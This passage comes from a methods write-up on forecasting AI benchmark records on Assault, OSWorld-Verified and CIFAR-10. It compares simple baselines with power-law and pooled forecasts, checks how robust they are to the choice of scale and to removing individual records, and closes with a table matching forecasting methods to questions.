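The actual record was 97.11%, a gain of 0.19. The average was closest in log-odds, but the separate power law and the repeated last improvement were only slightly behind.

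The pooled forecast is partly hindsight, because Erdil and Sevilla's data run to 2021 and may include CIFAR-10. Their data also contain no game scores, so the pooled forecast for Assault takes only the slope from their data and estimates the typical size from Assault's own history.

### Test the forecasts on the latest records

One held-out gain per benchmark provides very little evidence, so the test here covers the last three gains on each. Each forecast uses only the gains before it. The table gives the average size of the errors, first on the logarithmic scales and then in the original units.

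| Forecast | Assault, log ratio | Assault, points | OSWorld, log-odds | OSWorld, % points | CIFAR-10, log-odds | CIFAR-10, % points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 0.26 | 2,028 | 0.29 | 4.6 | 0.27 | 1.13 |
| Last improvement | 0.13 | 1,077 | 0.29 | 4.5 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Average improvement | 0.37 | 735 | 0.21 | 2.9 | 0.07 | 1.06 |
| Separate power law | 0.06 | 1,036 | 0.25 | 3.9 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
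| Pooled | 0.07 | – | 0.26 | – | 0.19 | – |

The zero-improvement baseline was bound to do badly on held-out records, so the last and average improvements are more useful baselines for forecasting the size of an improvement. On OSWorld-Verified and CIFAR-10, the average improvement beats both power-law methods, so these data give no reason to prefer the more complicated models for those two benchmarks.

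A forecast for a fixed date has to beat a baseline of zero improvement. According to the archive, a prediction in March 2015 that CIFAR-10's record would be the same a year later would have been exactly right. The same prediction made in May 2022 would have been right for ImageNet. OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet*, a community copy of the old leaderboard, shows a best score of 91.0% from that month and nothing higher through November 2024, when the list ends.

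### Change the conversion and remove a record

The best simple forecasting method depends on how the scores are converted. On Assault, the average past improvement is the least accurate forecast when improvements are measured as log ratios and the most accurate when they are measured in points. The jump from 628 to 3,359 was ordinary in points but by far the largest in relative terms, so it inflates every later average on the logarithmic scale. On CIFAR-10, the average ranks first in log-odds but next to last in percentage points.

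The separate power law's good result on Assault depends on the repeat test of DQN. Without that record, the first of the three fits has only three gains to use, 0.25, 2.05 and 0.50, and it predicts a gain of 1.27 instead of 0.36. The actual gain was 0.37. The average error of the separate fits rises from 0.06 to 0.49, while the pooled forecast's error rises only from 0.07 to 0.08. Borrowing the slope from other benchmarks made the forecast less accurate in some cases, but here it prevented a large error when one record was removed.

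Removing a record can also make a series longer. Without the 80.4% on OSWorld-Verified, scores of 73.1%, 73.3% and 75.2% become records, and the series has 12 instead of 10. An analyst who had kept only the original records would have missed these three scores.

These changes have less effect on the forecast for OSWorld-Verified's next record after 86.0%. With all ten records, the logarithmic methods predict 86.8% (pooled), 88.5% (separate), 88.7% (average) and 90.0% (last improvement). Removing the 80.4% record lowers none of these by more than 0.8 points. The same calculations in percentage points give 89.9% to 91.3%. A gain of roughly one to five points is therefore a reasonable but loose forecast. The pooled figure is probably too low, since five of the six held-out gains on OSWorld-Verified and CIFAR-10 were 2.4 to 6.7 times as large as the pooled method predicted.

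### Check the conclusions about pace

For the second question, the table divides CIFAR-10's history into three periods.

| Period | Percentage points a year | Log-odds a year |
|---|---|---|
| July 2011 to June 2013 | 5.4 | 0.45 |
| June 2013 to February 2015 | 3.4 | 0.62 |
| February 2015 to February 2018 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

Whether progress slowed down or sped up in 2013 depends entirely on the conversion, so no conclusion about that change survives.

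The slowdown after February 2015 does hold up under these checks. Compared with the whole period before, the pace fell by a factor of 23 in percentage points and 8 in log-odds. Without the 96.53% record, it still fell by a factor of three in log-odds. The archive could be missing a record, but even an unlisted score of 97.5% in August 2017 would raise the later pace to only 0.14 log-odds a year, against 0.53 before.

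Choosing the break after looking at the dates exaggerates the contrast, but the results that did not set a record support the same conclusion. Nine of the first 26 results set a record (counting the first), and the next 29 did not. People were clearly still using the benchmark, although some of these papers were testing a technique rather than trying for the best score. The plot by record index shows none of this, and the last gain looks ordinary there.

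The pace on OSWorld-Verified is also fairly stable. The record rose by 2.1 log-odds a year, and removing the first or last record gives a pace between 1.9 and 2.2. Including every verified result, with agent frameworks and coding tools, changes almost all the records, which then run from 53.1% to 90.2%, but the pace is still 2.1. These figures describe a single year and don't show that the pace will continue.

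### Match the method to the question

| Question | Data needed | Method |
|---|---|---|
| How large will the next record be, after a few improvements? | The series, plus many similar benchmarks | Pooled forecast, compared with the last and average improvements |
| How large will the next record be, after twenty or more? | The series alone | Separate power law, with the same comparisons |
| What will the record be on a given date? | At least 15 dated records | Models of size and timing, compared with no improvement |
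| Do improvements shrink from one record to the next? | Dozens of records, or hundreds of short series | Pooled slope |
| Has the pace changed? | Dated records and non-records on both sides of the change | Yearly rates on two scales, with each record removed in turn |
| Is the latest record better than the one before? | Both systems' results on every question | Paired comparison |
| Which of two benchmarks is harder? | Systems with scores on both | Joined capability scale |
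| Any trend, from one or two records | Not enough data | No estimate; report the scores and the number of attempts |
| Why has a record stood for years, with no later results listed? | A count of failed attempts | No estimate; a ceiling and neglect look the same |
| Any trend across a change of rules | Old systems tested again under the new rules | No estimate without new tests; start a new series |
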